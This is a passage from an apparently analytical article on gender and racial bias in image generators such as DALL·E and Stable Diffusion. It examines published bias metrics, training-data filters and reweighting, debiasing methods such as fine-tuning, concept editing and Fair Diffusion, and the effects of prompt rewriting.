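| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
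| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skin-tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

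OpenAI concludes that GPT-4o is less biased than DALL·E 3 on all of its metrics, while acknowledging that the pictures still show mostly men. The summary measures all improve, but a single entropy score does not show each group's share, and some groups became rarer. The East Asian share fell from 7% to 2% for individuals and from 13% to 4% for groups. Southeast Asian people and people with very dark skin stayed at 0% in every column. The white share for individuals fell by 23 points, most of which corresponds to a 19-point rise in the Black share.

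The gender entropy is much lower than the gender shares would suggest. A split of 86% to 14% across the whole set of pictures has an entropy of

−(0.86 × log₂ 0.86 + 0.14 × log₂ 0.14) ≈ 0.58,

but OpenAI published 0.17. For GPT-4o the same calculation gives 0.74, and OpenAI published 0.27. OpenAI therefore appears to have calculated the entropy for each prompt and averaged the results, so every prompt that yielded only one gender added a 0 to the average.

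The heterogeneous-output rate supports this reading. If DALL·E 3 had the same 14% chance of showing a woman on every prompt, about 95% of prompts would have produced both genders in OpenAI's 20 attempts. Only 35% did, while the other 65% produced one gender every time. With GPT-4o, 54% of prompts still produced only one gender.

A hypothetical set of 100 prompts can match all three published gender results for DALL·E 3. In this set, 55 prompts produce only images of men, 10 produce only images of women, and 35 produce a mix with about 11% women. The overall share of women is then 14%, the average entropy is 0.17 and the heterogeneous-output rate is 35%. For GPT-4o, a matching set would have 39 prompts that produce only men, 15 that produce only women and 46 that produce a mix with about 14% women. In this reconstruction, the share of women rises by seven points from DALL·E 3 to GPT-4o, and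 about five of those points come from prompts that produce only women. A user who asked for a doctor might have seen no change. Other combinations also fit the published numbers, so only results for each prompt could establish what happened.

GPT-4o's overall racial mix for single people has an entropy of about 0.53, fairly close to the published 0.36. It seems that the prompt often determined whether GPT-4o showed a man or a woman, but had less effect on race.

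The high heterogeneous-output rates for groups don't require much variety. Twenty pictures of three construction workers contain 60 people, and the prompt counts as mixed if just one of them is a woman. The gender figures for DALL·E 3's groups add up to 96%, although OpenAI says it rescaled its figures to total 100%.

The bias results do not include the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Chance could plausibly explain the rise from 35% to 46% in prompts that produced images of more than one gender if each system was tested on 100 prompts, but it would be an unlikely explanation with 400. OpenAI also chose the prompts, the categories and the earlier system to compare against. Other researchers could run their own tests, but they could not repeat this one without the full prompt list.

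A comparison of two products cannot show which mitigation helped, even if every figure is accurate. OpenAI did not publish results for GPT-4o with any bias mitigation switched off, and it said it planned to add more diverse post-training examples. The counts also do not measure how the pictures portray the people in them.

### Two accounts of DALL·E 3's defaults

In 2023 OpenAI described the people DALL·E 3 shows by default as disproportionately white, female and youthful. In a 2025 addendum, it reported that 86% of the people the system showed alone were men. The two accounts conflict only on gender, since most people were white in both and the addendum has no results for age.

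Different prompts could explain much of the gap. The early users chose their own prompts, and some may have asked for women. The 2025 test used prompts that left gender open, and at least some of these named occupations. The kind of prompt can reverse a model's apparent bias, as it did in Onoda and colleagues' tests of FLUX.1-dev, where the share of women differed by 56 points between prompts about "a person" and prompts about occupations. For DALL·E 3, a drop from a bare female majority to 14% would be about 37 points. A set of prompts with many male-dominated occupations could plausibly cause a drop that large, but OpenAI has not published the mix of prompts.

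The rewriter had also changed. The 2023 description covers the system before OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions, whereas the 2025 test reached DALL·E 3 through a chat model after that change. Rewriting that described men and women equally often would have moved the share of women towards 50% rather than reducing it to 14%. The new instructions are therefore a poor explanation for the reversal, unless they worked very differently from what OpenAI intended.

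OpenAI had tuned the rewriter's instructions to diversify people in response to open prompts, yet in 2025 the people generated from such prompts were still 90% white in pictures of one person and 81% white in pictures of groups. Perhaps the rewriter had little effect on these prompts, or OpenAI had changed the instructions again since 2023. OpenAI didn't specify in the addendum which instructions were active. To find out how much the rewriting mattered, OpenAI would have to run one set of prompts through DALL·E 3 with the original instructions, with the tuned instructions and with no rewriter.

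### Missing demographic results in later cards

In March 2025 OpenAI said it would use entropy and the frequency of heterogeneous outputs as "key metrics" of progress towards a more representative model. Neither measure appears in its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5.

OpenAI introduced GPT Image 1.5, the first successor to the GPT-4o generator, in December 2025. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) describes more precise editing, better text and an improved ability to draw many small faces, but contains no results on bias. For the 1.5 release, OpenAI's card for version 2.0 links to this launch post rather than to a separate system card.

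OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for version 2.0 reports how often the system broke content policies on prompts OpenAI had designed to make it do so. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 generated images (22%) broke a policy, and the checks on prompts and images together caught 658 of them. In thinking mode, in which the system reasons before it draws, 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%) broke a policy, and the checks caught 406. In both modes, about 99% of the images either complied with the policies or were stopped by the checks.

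These tests are meant to measure policy violations, not default depictions. A system that showed a white man every time someone asked for a picture of a doctor would not break any of the policies and could get a perfect score. OpenAI attributes the lower violation rate in thinking mode to training that teaches the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. Such changes could affect how a picture portrays people, but the published results only record whether the picture broke a policy.

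The September 2026 card for version 2.5 gives results for nine policy categories, of which "Hate" is the closest to the portrayal of social groups. The main model responded to 87.7% of the prompts in this category with a safe image, while the safeguards blocked 11.9% and missed 0.36%. For version 2.0 the figures were 82.7%, 16.9% and 0.36%. The newer version therefore blocked fewer prompts without letting more hateful images through. These results cover deliberate attempts to demean a group and do not measure the stereotypes that appear when a user has no such intention.

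OpenAI says it filtered the training data for version 2.5 to remove personal information and reduce harmful or sensitive content. The 2.5 card does not discuss whether the filters changed how often women or any other group appear, which OpenAI had considered in its DALL·E 3 card. The GPT-4o addendum reported how often the system rejected acceptable requests, but the cards for 2.0 and 2.5 give no such rate for ordinary image requests. Without it, readers can't tell whether better policy scores came with more wrongful refusals, or which groups those refusals affected.

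Google's cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image contain no demographic results either. They focus on quality, which Google mostly measured by asking people to choose between images from competing systems and converting their choices into chess-style Elo ratings. In the February 2026 card, Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.1 Flash Image an overall preference rating of 1,079 when it can reason and search, compared with 1,047 for GPT Image 1.5. On the usual Elo scale, people would choose Google's image about 55% of the time. These ratings do not measure whether the people in the preferred images were more varied or more stereotyped.

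The June 2026 card gives ratings for more rivals, including Grok Imagine, Flux 2 Pro and Seedream. A study of this kind could ask judges which image portrays a person more respectfully, but none of Google DeepMind's reported categories covers this. The only measure of diversity concerns artistic styles in images that are not meant to look natural. All three cards recommend the models for "historically accurate scenes" but also list factual accuracy as a remaining weakness. None of them reports how often the models show the right people in a historical scene.

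A developer may run demographic tests and keep the results private, so their absence from a card does not prove that nobody measured bias. But without published results, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI built on the improvements it reported in 2025, or whether balance improved or worsened between GPT-4o and version 2.5.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with its products. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists a system card for this version and describes it as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance (ways to identify an image as AI-generated). The description does not mention bias or demographic results, although "safety evaluations" could include them.

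## Experiments on training data and model weights

System cards rarely compare a model with and without a single mitigation. OpenAI published one such comparison in 2022, in an account of how it prepared the training data for DALL·E 2. It trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with identical settings, one on the full set of captioned web images and the other on the same set with violent and sexual images filtered out.

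### How a content filter removed women

OpenAI built its filters for violent and sexual images by training classifiers on a few hundred examples, then asking people to label images that the classifiers tended to get wrong. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, even if that meant losing many harmless ones, because adding to what a model has learned is easier than removing it. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

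The filtered model produced less explicit content, as OpenAI had intended, but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that biased classifiers and sexualised web images of women caused the drop.

OpenAI measured the filters' effect on the whole data set by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If a collection started with 50 images of women and 50 of men, cuts of that size would leave 43 and 47, and the share of women would fall from 50% to 47.8%.

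Such a small loss can't explain the CEO pictures by itself. If women had appeared in 30% of the CEO images in the training data, the same cuts would have lowered their share only to about 28%. The filters may have removed women executives at a much higher rate than women in general, or training may have exaggerated a small change. The result could also be due to chance, because OpenAI describes only one pair of models and published no image counts for the prompt. The caption counts also miss every picture of a woman whose caption doesn't mention her gender.

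### How reweighting repairs the damage

OpenAI rebalanced the filtered data by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photos, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog. Doubling the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on each dog photo restores the balance, because it has the same effect as including the photo twice.

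Real data contain too many categories to correct by hand. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, using equal numbers of images from each. Let u(x) be how common a kind of image x is in the unfiltered set, and f(x) how common it is in the filtered set. By Bayes' rule, an accurate classifier gives

P(unfiltered | x) = u(x) / (u(x) + f(x)),

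P(filtered | x) = f(x) / (u(x) + f(x)).

Dividing the first line by the second gives the weight:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x) = u(x) / f(x).

Because f(x) · w(x) = u(x), the weighted data have the same proportions as the unfiltered data. If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

The reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that learned exactly which images the filters keep would give every surviving image the same weight, which would change nothing. If the filters keep 95% of the data, for example, every surviving image becomes more common by a factor of 1/0.95 and gets a weight of 0.95. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model so that it would pick up broad kinds of image instead of the exact line between kept and removed ones.

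In the example with 43 women and 47 men, giving each image of a woman a weight of 47/43 ≈ 1.09 relative to each image of a man makes the two groups count equally. In OpenAI's data, reweighting changed the reductions of 14% and 6% to 1% for one word and −1% (a slight increase) for the other. OpenAI lists the two words in a different order each time, so it isn't clear which result belongs to "woman", but the results differ by only about two percentage points. OpenAI also trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the new weights. On the prompts where filtering had made the bias worse, its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model.

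This kind of reweighting restores the original skew. If the unfiltered data contain 20 female and 80 male engineers, the filters leave about 17 and 75, and the weights bring the ratio back to 20 to 80. OpenAI said it was correcting only the bias its filters had added, and that fixing the original data was a harder problem. A model trained on the reweighted data should still show mostly men for the prompt "a ceo".

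OpenAI has not released that data, but a public collection gives some idea of the makeup of such data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) automatically labelled the people in LAION-400M, a collection of web images related to the one used to train Stable Diffusion. About 42% of them were labelled as men and 35% as women. The White category was about four times as large as the next largest, Black.

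The method can also weight only the pictures that the filter leaves in. If a filter removes every picture of women in some setting, other pictures of women have to be given more weight to compensate. The word counts could then return to normal while the data still show women in a narrower range of ways.

### DALL·E 3's looser filters

OpenAI wrote in 2022 that more precise filters could let it keep more data and perhaps reduce bias further. For DALL·E 3, it combined looser broad filters with narrower specific ones. Women were over-represented among the images that the stricter filters caught, so this change returned a disproportionate number of pictures of women to the training set. A looser filter also keeps settings and poses that would be missing if a developer only reweighted the pictures left by a stricter one.

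OpenAI credits the looser filters with reducing bias but gives no figures for the reduction. Looser filters also let more suggestive material into training, so the system relies more on later safeguards. On a set of prompts designed to provoke unintended suggestive images, the launch version of the whole system produced them 0.7% of the time.

### Which groups other filters remove

Stability AI's adult-content filter for Stable Diffusion 2 caused a different problem. It "dramatically cut down" the number of people in the training data, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The data set improved pictures of buildings, interiors, landscapes and wildlife, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Stability AI did not say which groups lost the most images.

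Work on LAION suggests that the losses would have been uneven. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) retrieved the 100 images closest to the caption "<country> body" for each country. On average, 22% were nude images. For Japan, over 90% were, and Indonesia, Thailand and India were also in the top five. A perfect nudity filter would therefore leave 78 of the 100 images for an average country and fewer than 10 for Japan. The word "body" makes nude results more likely, so these figures don't apply to all images of Japanese people, and Schramowski did not test a filter. Still, the figures suggest that a filter that ignores nationality could remove more images of some nationalities than of others.

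Quality filters can also reduce how often some groups appear in training data. Many developers of image and language models use CLIP to discard images that don't match their captions well. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audits this method on CommonPool, a large web collection from the DataComp project. CLIP filtering was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ identity and to non-Western regions. Some of the groups it cut most were already rare, so it widened existing gaps.

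*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines a program that scores how attractive images look, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. The audit compares captions above and below a score of 6.5 using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(word and kept) / (P(word) · P(kept)) ].

A positive PMI means that images with the word in their captions pass more often than average. For example, if 10% of all images pass but 12% of images whose captions mention women pass, the PMI for women is log(1.2), which is above zero. The audit found that images were more likely to pass if their captions mentioned women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians. Images whose captions mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were more likely to fail.

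The aesthetics predictor favours images whose captions mention women, whereas OpenAI's content filters removed such images more often. A developer who used both kinds of filter might keep a reasonable number of women but change which women appear, because the content filter removes pictures that look sexual and the predictor then selects ones that look attractive. This matters in practice because Stable Diffusion 1.5 received extra training on images that the predictor had selected.

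Both audits share a weakness with OpenAI's word counts, because a photograph of two women on their wedding day counts as LGBTQ+ data only if the caption says so. Still, images with such captions are the ones that teach a model what to draw when a prompt names the group, so losing them could make the model worse at drawing "a lesbian couple" even if the total number of images of women doesn't change. Unlike OpenAI, neither audit trained an image model on the data before and after filtering, so the effect on finished pictures is an inference.

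### How caption wording can look like amplification

Even without a filter, a model's pictures can look more skewed than its data. Seshadri and colleagues measured the difference for each occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, with 10% and 25%, the apparent amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

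Women made up 25% of the engineer images in the training data, compared with 10% of those the model generated. The training share was higher because it included images whose captions indicated gender, 40% of which showed women. Among training images whose captions left gender open, as the prompt does, the share of women was also 10%.

Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer in several ways, and the average fell each time.

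| Training images compared with the generated ones | Average apparent amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Only similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Any caption that names the occupation, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

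The choice of similar captions matters because a word can mean different things in captions and prompts. Captions with "president" often refer to the head of a company or a club, but the model generated heads of state when prompted with the word alone. In the last row, the researchers used the training captions as prompts, which removed any difference in wording. For captions without gender words, 2.05 points still remained.

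With similar captions and no gender words, the remaining gap was 1.11 points for prompts asking for "a photo of the face of" someone in an occupation, but 8.72 points for those asking for "a portrait photo of" them. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) matched training images to prompts with CLIP instead of searching the captions, and found a more mixed pattern. Stable Diffusion's gender skew was stronger than the data's for 56% of occupations, about the same for 22% and weaker for 22%.

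If captions cause the apparent amplification, the developer can rewrite them to resemble users' prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Whatever the cause, women make up 10% of the engineers that users see when they ask for one. The GLIDE comparison avoids the caption problem because both models received the same prompt.

### Fine-tuning a model towards a chosen mix

Restoring the original data leaves the original skew, so some researchers change the trained network instead. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) train the network towards a mix of genders or races that the developer chooses. The network generates a batch of images, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each face. The method then finds the smallest set of changes that would bring the batch to the target. If eight of ten doctors look male and the target is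 five, it marks about three of the men for change, starting with those whose faces the classifier rates as least clearly male.

Training then reduces a combined loss,

L = L_align + λ₁ · L_image + λ₂ · L_face.

The first term is high when faces don't match their assigned groups. The second penalises differences from the pictures the original model would have made, and the third penalises faces that don't resemble real ones. The λs set how much each penalty counts. The model generates an image in many denoising steps. Tracing the loss back through all of them makes training unstable, so the method uses a simplified calculation that treats the steps separately.

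Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They changed only the text encoder, by adding a small set of weights. Their bias score is the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over every pair of groups. For two genders, a score of 0.67 means a split of about 83% to 17%, and 0.23 means about 62% to 38%. The table also includes Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method that edits weights directly.

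| Method and target | Gender bias | Race bias | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| UCE for gender | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| UCE for race | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| UCE for both | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The columns have different maximums. A model that always shows one group scores 1 for gender, but only 0.5 for four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations. The original model's scores of 0.42 for race and 0.21 for the combinations are therefore close to the worst possible.

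Fine-tuning worked well on the trait it targeted, but balancing race alone made gender slightly less balanced. Balancing gender and race together reduced the share of people aged about 40 or over from 20.2% to 14.7%. A developer who measured only gender and race would have missed this drop. Adding a target of 25% older people raised the share to 24.8% without making gender or race less balanced.

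For the race results, Shen and colleagues combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one category because the classifiers had trouble telling some groups apart. A model could therefore get a perfect score without ever showing anyone Middle Eastern or Latino.

Fine-tuning the denoising network instead of the text encoder gave almost the same gender score, 0.22, but sometimes damaged skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and people would assign to the other, because training had partly fitted the network to the classifier. Training on occupations, sports and other kinds of prompt together seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features. The benefit carried over only partly to 40 prompts with more varied wording, on which the version trained for both gender and race still had a gender bias of 0.32 and a race bias of 0.30.

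### Editing a concept directly

UCE changes the layers that connect the words of a prompt to the image. It does not need a round of training. The developer chooses what these layers should output for a concept such as "doctor", then solves for new weights W that minimise

Σᵢ ‖W·cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖².

Here cᵢ is the encoded text of a concept to edit, vᵢ is the new output for it, and cⱼ is a concept that should stay unchanged. The first sum makes the edit, and the second limits damage to everything else. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the edit takes much less computation than fine-tuning.

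In the tests by Shen and colleagues, UCE kept pictures closer to the originals than fine-tuning did but barely reduced bias. It lowered the gender bias score only from 0.67 to 0.59 when aimed at gender alone, and raised it to 0.72 when aimed at gender and race together. These results come from the developers of a competing method. They also point out that similarity to the original is not always desirable, because a picture of a man has to change a lot to become a picture of a woman.

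### Steering each picture with Fair Diffusion

Fair Diffusion leaves the weights alone and steers the sampling. The system looks for a known concept, such as "firefighter", in a table of instructions. If it finds one, it adds a term γ to the usual guided estimate at each denoising step:

new estimate = guided estimate + γ.

For gender, γ pushes each picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. The direction is random for each picture. With equal odds, about half the pictures should show women, and a user who wants 70% women can change the odds.

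Friedrich and colleagues tested this on 150 occupations, 86 of which leaned male and 64 female. In both groups, the median share of women moved to within four percentage points of 50%. Most of each picture stayed the same apart from the person's apparent gender. Results for individual occupations still varied, and "dishwasher" was especially difficult because the word also names a machine.

Equal odds don't guarantee a balanced set of pictures. If the system makes four pictures of a firefighter, the chance that all four show the same gender is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. A bigger limitation is that the system does nothing about occupations missing from its table. The experiment treated gender as binary, and instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results. Friedrich and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same control to make pictures more stereotyped. Smith and colleagues add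 that steering at every step makes generation considerably slower.

### A balance that changes with the guidance strength

Researchers usually test such fixes at one guidance strength, even though users of downloaded models can change it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, tested what happens when they do. They divide the bias at strength w into two parts:

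total bias = (share at w − share at the reference strength) + (share at the reference strength − target share).

Fine-tuning and concept editing reduce the second part. The first part can remain, because it comes from the guidance.

To debias Stable Diffusion 1.5, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy with Shen and colleagues' method and edited another with UCE, both at the usual guidance scale of 7.5. They then generated pictures of 33 occupations at five guidance scales from 2.5 to 12.5. On average, the share of women for an occupation varied by 19.3 points across the scales in the fine-tuned model and by 13.2 points in the edited one. A fine-tuned model that shows 50% women at the usual scale could therefore show 40% at one scale and 59% at another. Kim and colleagues also tried two versions of the UCE edit that covered several scales, but these did not reduce the variation, with ranges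 of 13.7 and 30.6 points.

The cause lies in the empty prompt that guidance subtracts. Suppose images differ only in gender, and let O be the odds of a woman, meaning the share of women divided by the share of men. Guidance of strength w then changes the odds to roughly

O_guided = O_prompt × (O_prompt / O_empty)^w.

If the prompt alone gives 50% women and the empty prompt gives 63%, then O_prompt is 1 and O_empty is about 1.70. With w = 1, the guided odds are 0.59, or 37% women. Guidance shifts the balanced prompt towards men because the empty prompt produces mostly women.

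Real images differ in many other ways, but the measurements fit this account. Stronger guidance tended to raise the share of women only when that share was already above about 61% in Stable Diffusion 3, or about 63% in FLUX.2. In FLUX.2, guidance exaggerated the real-world majority in 96% of tests on occupations where most US workers are men, but in only 40% of tests on those where most are women. That could be one reason image models over-represent men more often than women.

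Kim and colleagues' remedy, StayFair, replaces the empty prompt with one shifted towards men or women by an amount chosen for each prompt. It reduced the range from 19.3 to 9.4 points in the fine-tuned model and from 13.2 to 7.6 in the edited model, with similar image quality. The largest deviation from 50% across the five settings fell by only 3.1 and 1.2 points, so StayFair makes the mix steadier but mostly leaves an existing skew in place.

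A later audit by a separate team supports this. Rahman and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair, using a faster model that predicts what the full one would generate. They allowed a gap of up to 10 points from an even balance of masculine and feminine appearance. StayFair reduced the worst gap from 37–47 points to 16–26 for "lawyer" and from 41–51 points to 34–44 for "librarian", but both still exceeded the limit. The result for "scientist" was inconclusive with or without StayFair.

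### Methods developers are known to use

OpenAI filtered and reweighted DALL·E 2's training data. It also removed near-duplicate images to stop the model from copying them. This removed almost a quarter of the data, about five times as much as the content filters did, but OpenAI did not publish figures on how it changed the frequency of words such as "woman" and "man". Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and Google reports filtering the data for its recent image models.

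The closest known use of anything like Fair Diffusion is in DALL·E 3, which steered flagged images to make them less sexualised, not to change the mix of people shown. OpenAI's plan to add more diverse examples to GPT-4o's post-training could involve something like fine-tuning towards a target mix, but OpenAI hasn't described the method or said what mix it wants.

None of the developers' documents cited so far mention UCE, StayFair, Fair Diffusion or the fine-tuning method of Shen and colleagues. Researchers tested all four on open-weight models. The code for Fair Diffusion and for Shen and colleagues' method is public, so anyone who runs Stable Diffusion can add these fixes without the developer's involvement.

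## Experiments on prompt rewriting and system prompts

A developer can also change who appears in images by changing the text that reaches the image model, leaving the network and the sampling unchanged. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a measure for DALL·E 2 that probably worked this way.

### DALL·E 2's diversity change

The measure applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI intended the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population. It said the measure operated "at the system level", outside the trained network, but did not explain further how it worked. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds when the measure was on.

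OpenAI did not publish the two shares behind that ratio. If it compares the shares of users who said yes, the earlier share was at most 1/12, or 8.3%. The share could have risen from 1% to 12%, or from 8% to 96%. In the first case, most users would still have seen no diversity.

OpenAI also left out the number of users and images, the prompts, and which groups became more common. A set of images could fit the description "diverse backgrounds" and still differ greatly from the makeup of the world's population. The figure doesn't measure how the images portrayed people, or how often the mitigation altered people it should have left alone.

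*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a complaint from a user of OpenAI's developer forum whose storyboard character changed ethnicity from one image to the next. This would happen if the system chose new traits each time a prompt left them unspecified. That behavior helps a user who wants a varied set of firefighters, but a user who wants the same firefighter in six pictures has to state the traits in every prompt.

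### DALL·E 3's conditional rewriting

OpenAI explained more about DALL·E 3, for which ChatGPT wrote the prompt that the image model received. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to add details about people only when the request lacked them, and it calls a prompt with enough detail "grounded". For "A portrait of a veterinarian", ChatGPT wrote several detailed scenes, each with its own veterinarian. After OpenAI tuned the instructions, these descriptions covered a wider range of people.

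OpenAI tested six versions of the rewriter. They differed in whether OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT's instructions and whether a second language model revised the prompt again.

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second model | GPT-4 as second model | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing latency, performance and user experience. Tuning the instructions had raised the score by 3.2 points, and adding the best second model would have raised it by another 13.1, so the launch version achieved about a fifth of the improvement that OpenAI had shown to be possible.

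The scores combine accuracy on several sub-tasks that OpenAI does not list, and OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. They also appear to be based on the rewritten text rather than the pictures, since OpenAI describes the test as checking whether the rewriter added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. A rewriter could get a perfect score and still have little effect on the pictures if some of the added words did not affect the image model's output.

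### Side effects of the added words

OpenAI's prompt rewriter, especially in early versions, sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to things that weren't human, a problem OpenAI calls over-grounding. In one example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles to a scene about tiny potato kings and their palace. This is a mild over-correction, but the same mistake in a historical scene would be a factual error.

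Describing one person in a prompt can also change how another person looks. OpenAI compared two versions of a prompt about a concert in which a woman plays the violin beside a man with a guitar. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the prompt did not specify her ethnicity. When it described him as African, she did not change in the same way. Rewriting a prompt to specify only some of the people in a scene may therefore also change how the others look.

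Programmers who used DALL·E 3 through the API could read the rewritten prompts. For *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril tested four gender-neutral prompts about German candidates for the European Parliament in spring 2024. One prompt, in German, asked for Hannah Neumann addressing a crowd. The rewritten version began "A blonde female politician is giving a speech in front of a crowd". The rewriter had translated the prompt into English, removed the name, and added a gender, an occupation and a hair color. Removing the name fits OpenAI's policy on public figures.

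The rewriter expanded a seven-word prompt about Martin Häusling having dinner with staff into a paragraph. It described Häusling as a middle-aged Caucasian man in business casual clothes, and the staff as two women, one Black and one Middle Eastern, and two men, one Hispanic and one South Asian. It also specified a warm, convivial mood and a positive office culture.

Popular AI reports a similar case from January 2024, in which a developer asked for an image of a child called Kate making pizza with friends. The rewrite described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, the same five labels as in the Häusling prompt. Neither rewrite included anyone East Asian.

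The repeated labels suggest a fixed list, and some evidence supports this. Popular AI cites Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben's account of the instructions that Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions told ChatGPT to state people's gender and ancestry and to assign ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone by January 2024.

The removal of the equal-probability rule could help explain why DALL·E 3 still showed mostly white people in OpenAI's 2025 tests, since a working rule would have produced a very different mix. But the API's rewritten prompts from spring 2024 still listed varied ancestries, so its rewriter may have followed different instructions from the app's.

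### Rewriting for quality can add stereotypes

Many prompt rewriters are meant only to make images more detailed, but they can also specify a person's gender and age. *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, first published in December 2025, includes a test in which a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, expanded 256 plain occupation prompts into long descriptions. The model described a credit analyst as a woman in her late twenties in a sleek black suit, a home health aide as a woman in her late forties, and a cab driver as a man with a weathered face, using the pronoun "he".

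*Aligned but Stereotypical?* gives results from a second automatic judge for six models, and in all six the expanded prompts produced more skewed images than the plain ones. Part of that increase may come from the study's design. The researchers generated ten images from each expanded prompt, so if the prompt included the word "woman", all ten images were likely to show one. A product that rewrites every request afresh could describe a woman the first time and a man the next.

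### System prompts that don't mention gender or race

In some newer image models, a language model reads the user's prompt together with a system prompt and passes its internal representation, a set of numbers, to the image generator. There may be no rewritten prompt for anyone to see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* closely examines two such models, SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image.

Their default system prompts look harmless, since neither contains an instruction to choose a gender or race. Qwen-Image's instruction is to describe how the objects and background look and are arranged, including any text. SANA 1.5's calls for an "Enhanced prompt" with concrete visual details and includes examples of a sleeping cat and a busy street with "a diverse crowd".

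To see whether the instructions still had an effect, the researchers compared the representation of each occupation with those of male words such as "man" and "his" and female words such as "woman" and "hers". They calculated

gender lean = cos(m, o) − cos(f, o),

where o represents the occupation, m the average of the male words and f the average of the female words. A positive result means that the occupation lies closer to the male words. Removing the system prompt made the leans smaller. It also reduced the number of gendered words when the researchers had the language model turn its representations back into text.

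The demographic traits in that text matched those in the finished images 64% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often they would have matched by chance. If most of the text and most of the images leaned male, many matches would occur even without a causal link.

The default system prompts made little difference to the finished images, which give a more direct test. The bias score runs from 0 for an equal mix of groups to 1 for a single group, averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Across all 1,024 prompts, removing the system prompt lowered the score from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA 1.5. For gender alone, SANA 1.5 became slightly more skewed without the system prompt, rising from 0.906 to 0.916. The researchers ran each test once with fixed random seeds, so differences of about 0.01 could be noise. The system prompts may add some skew,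 but most of the skew remains without them.

### FairPro

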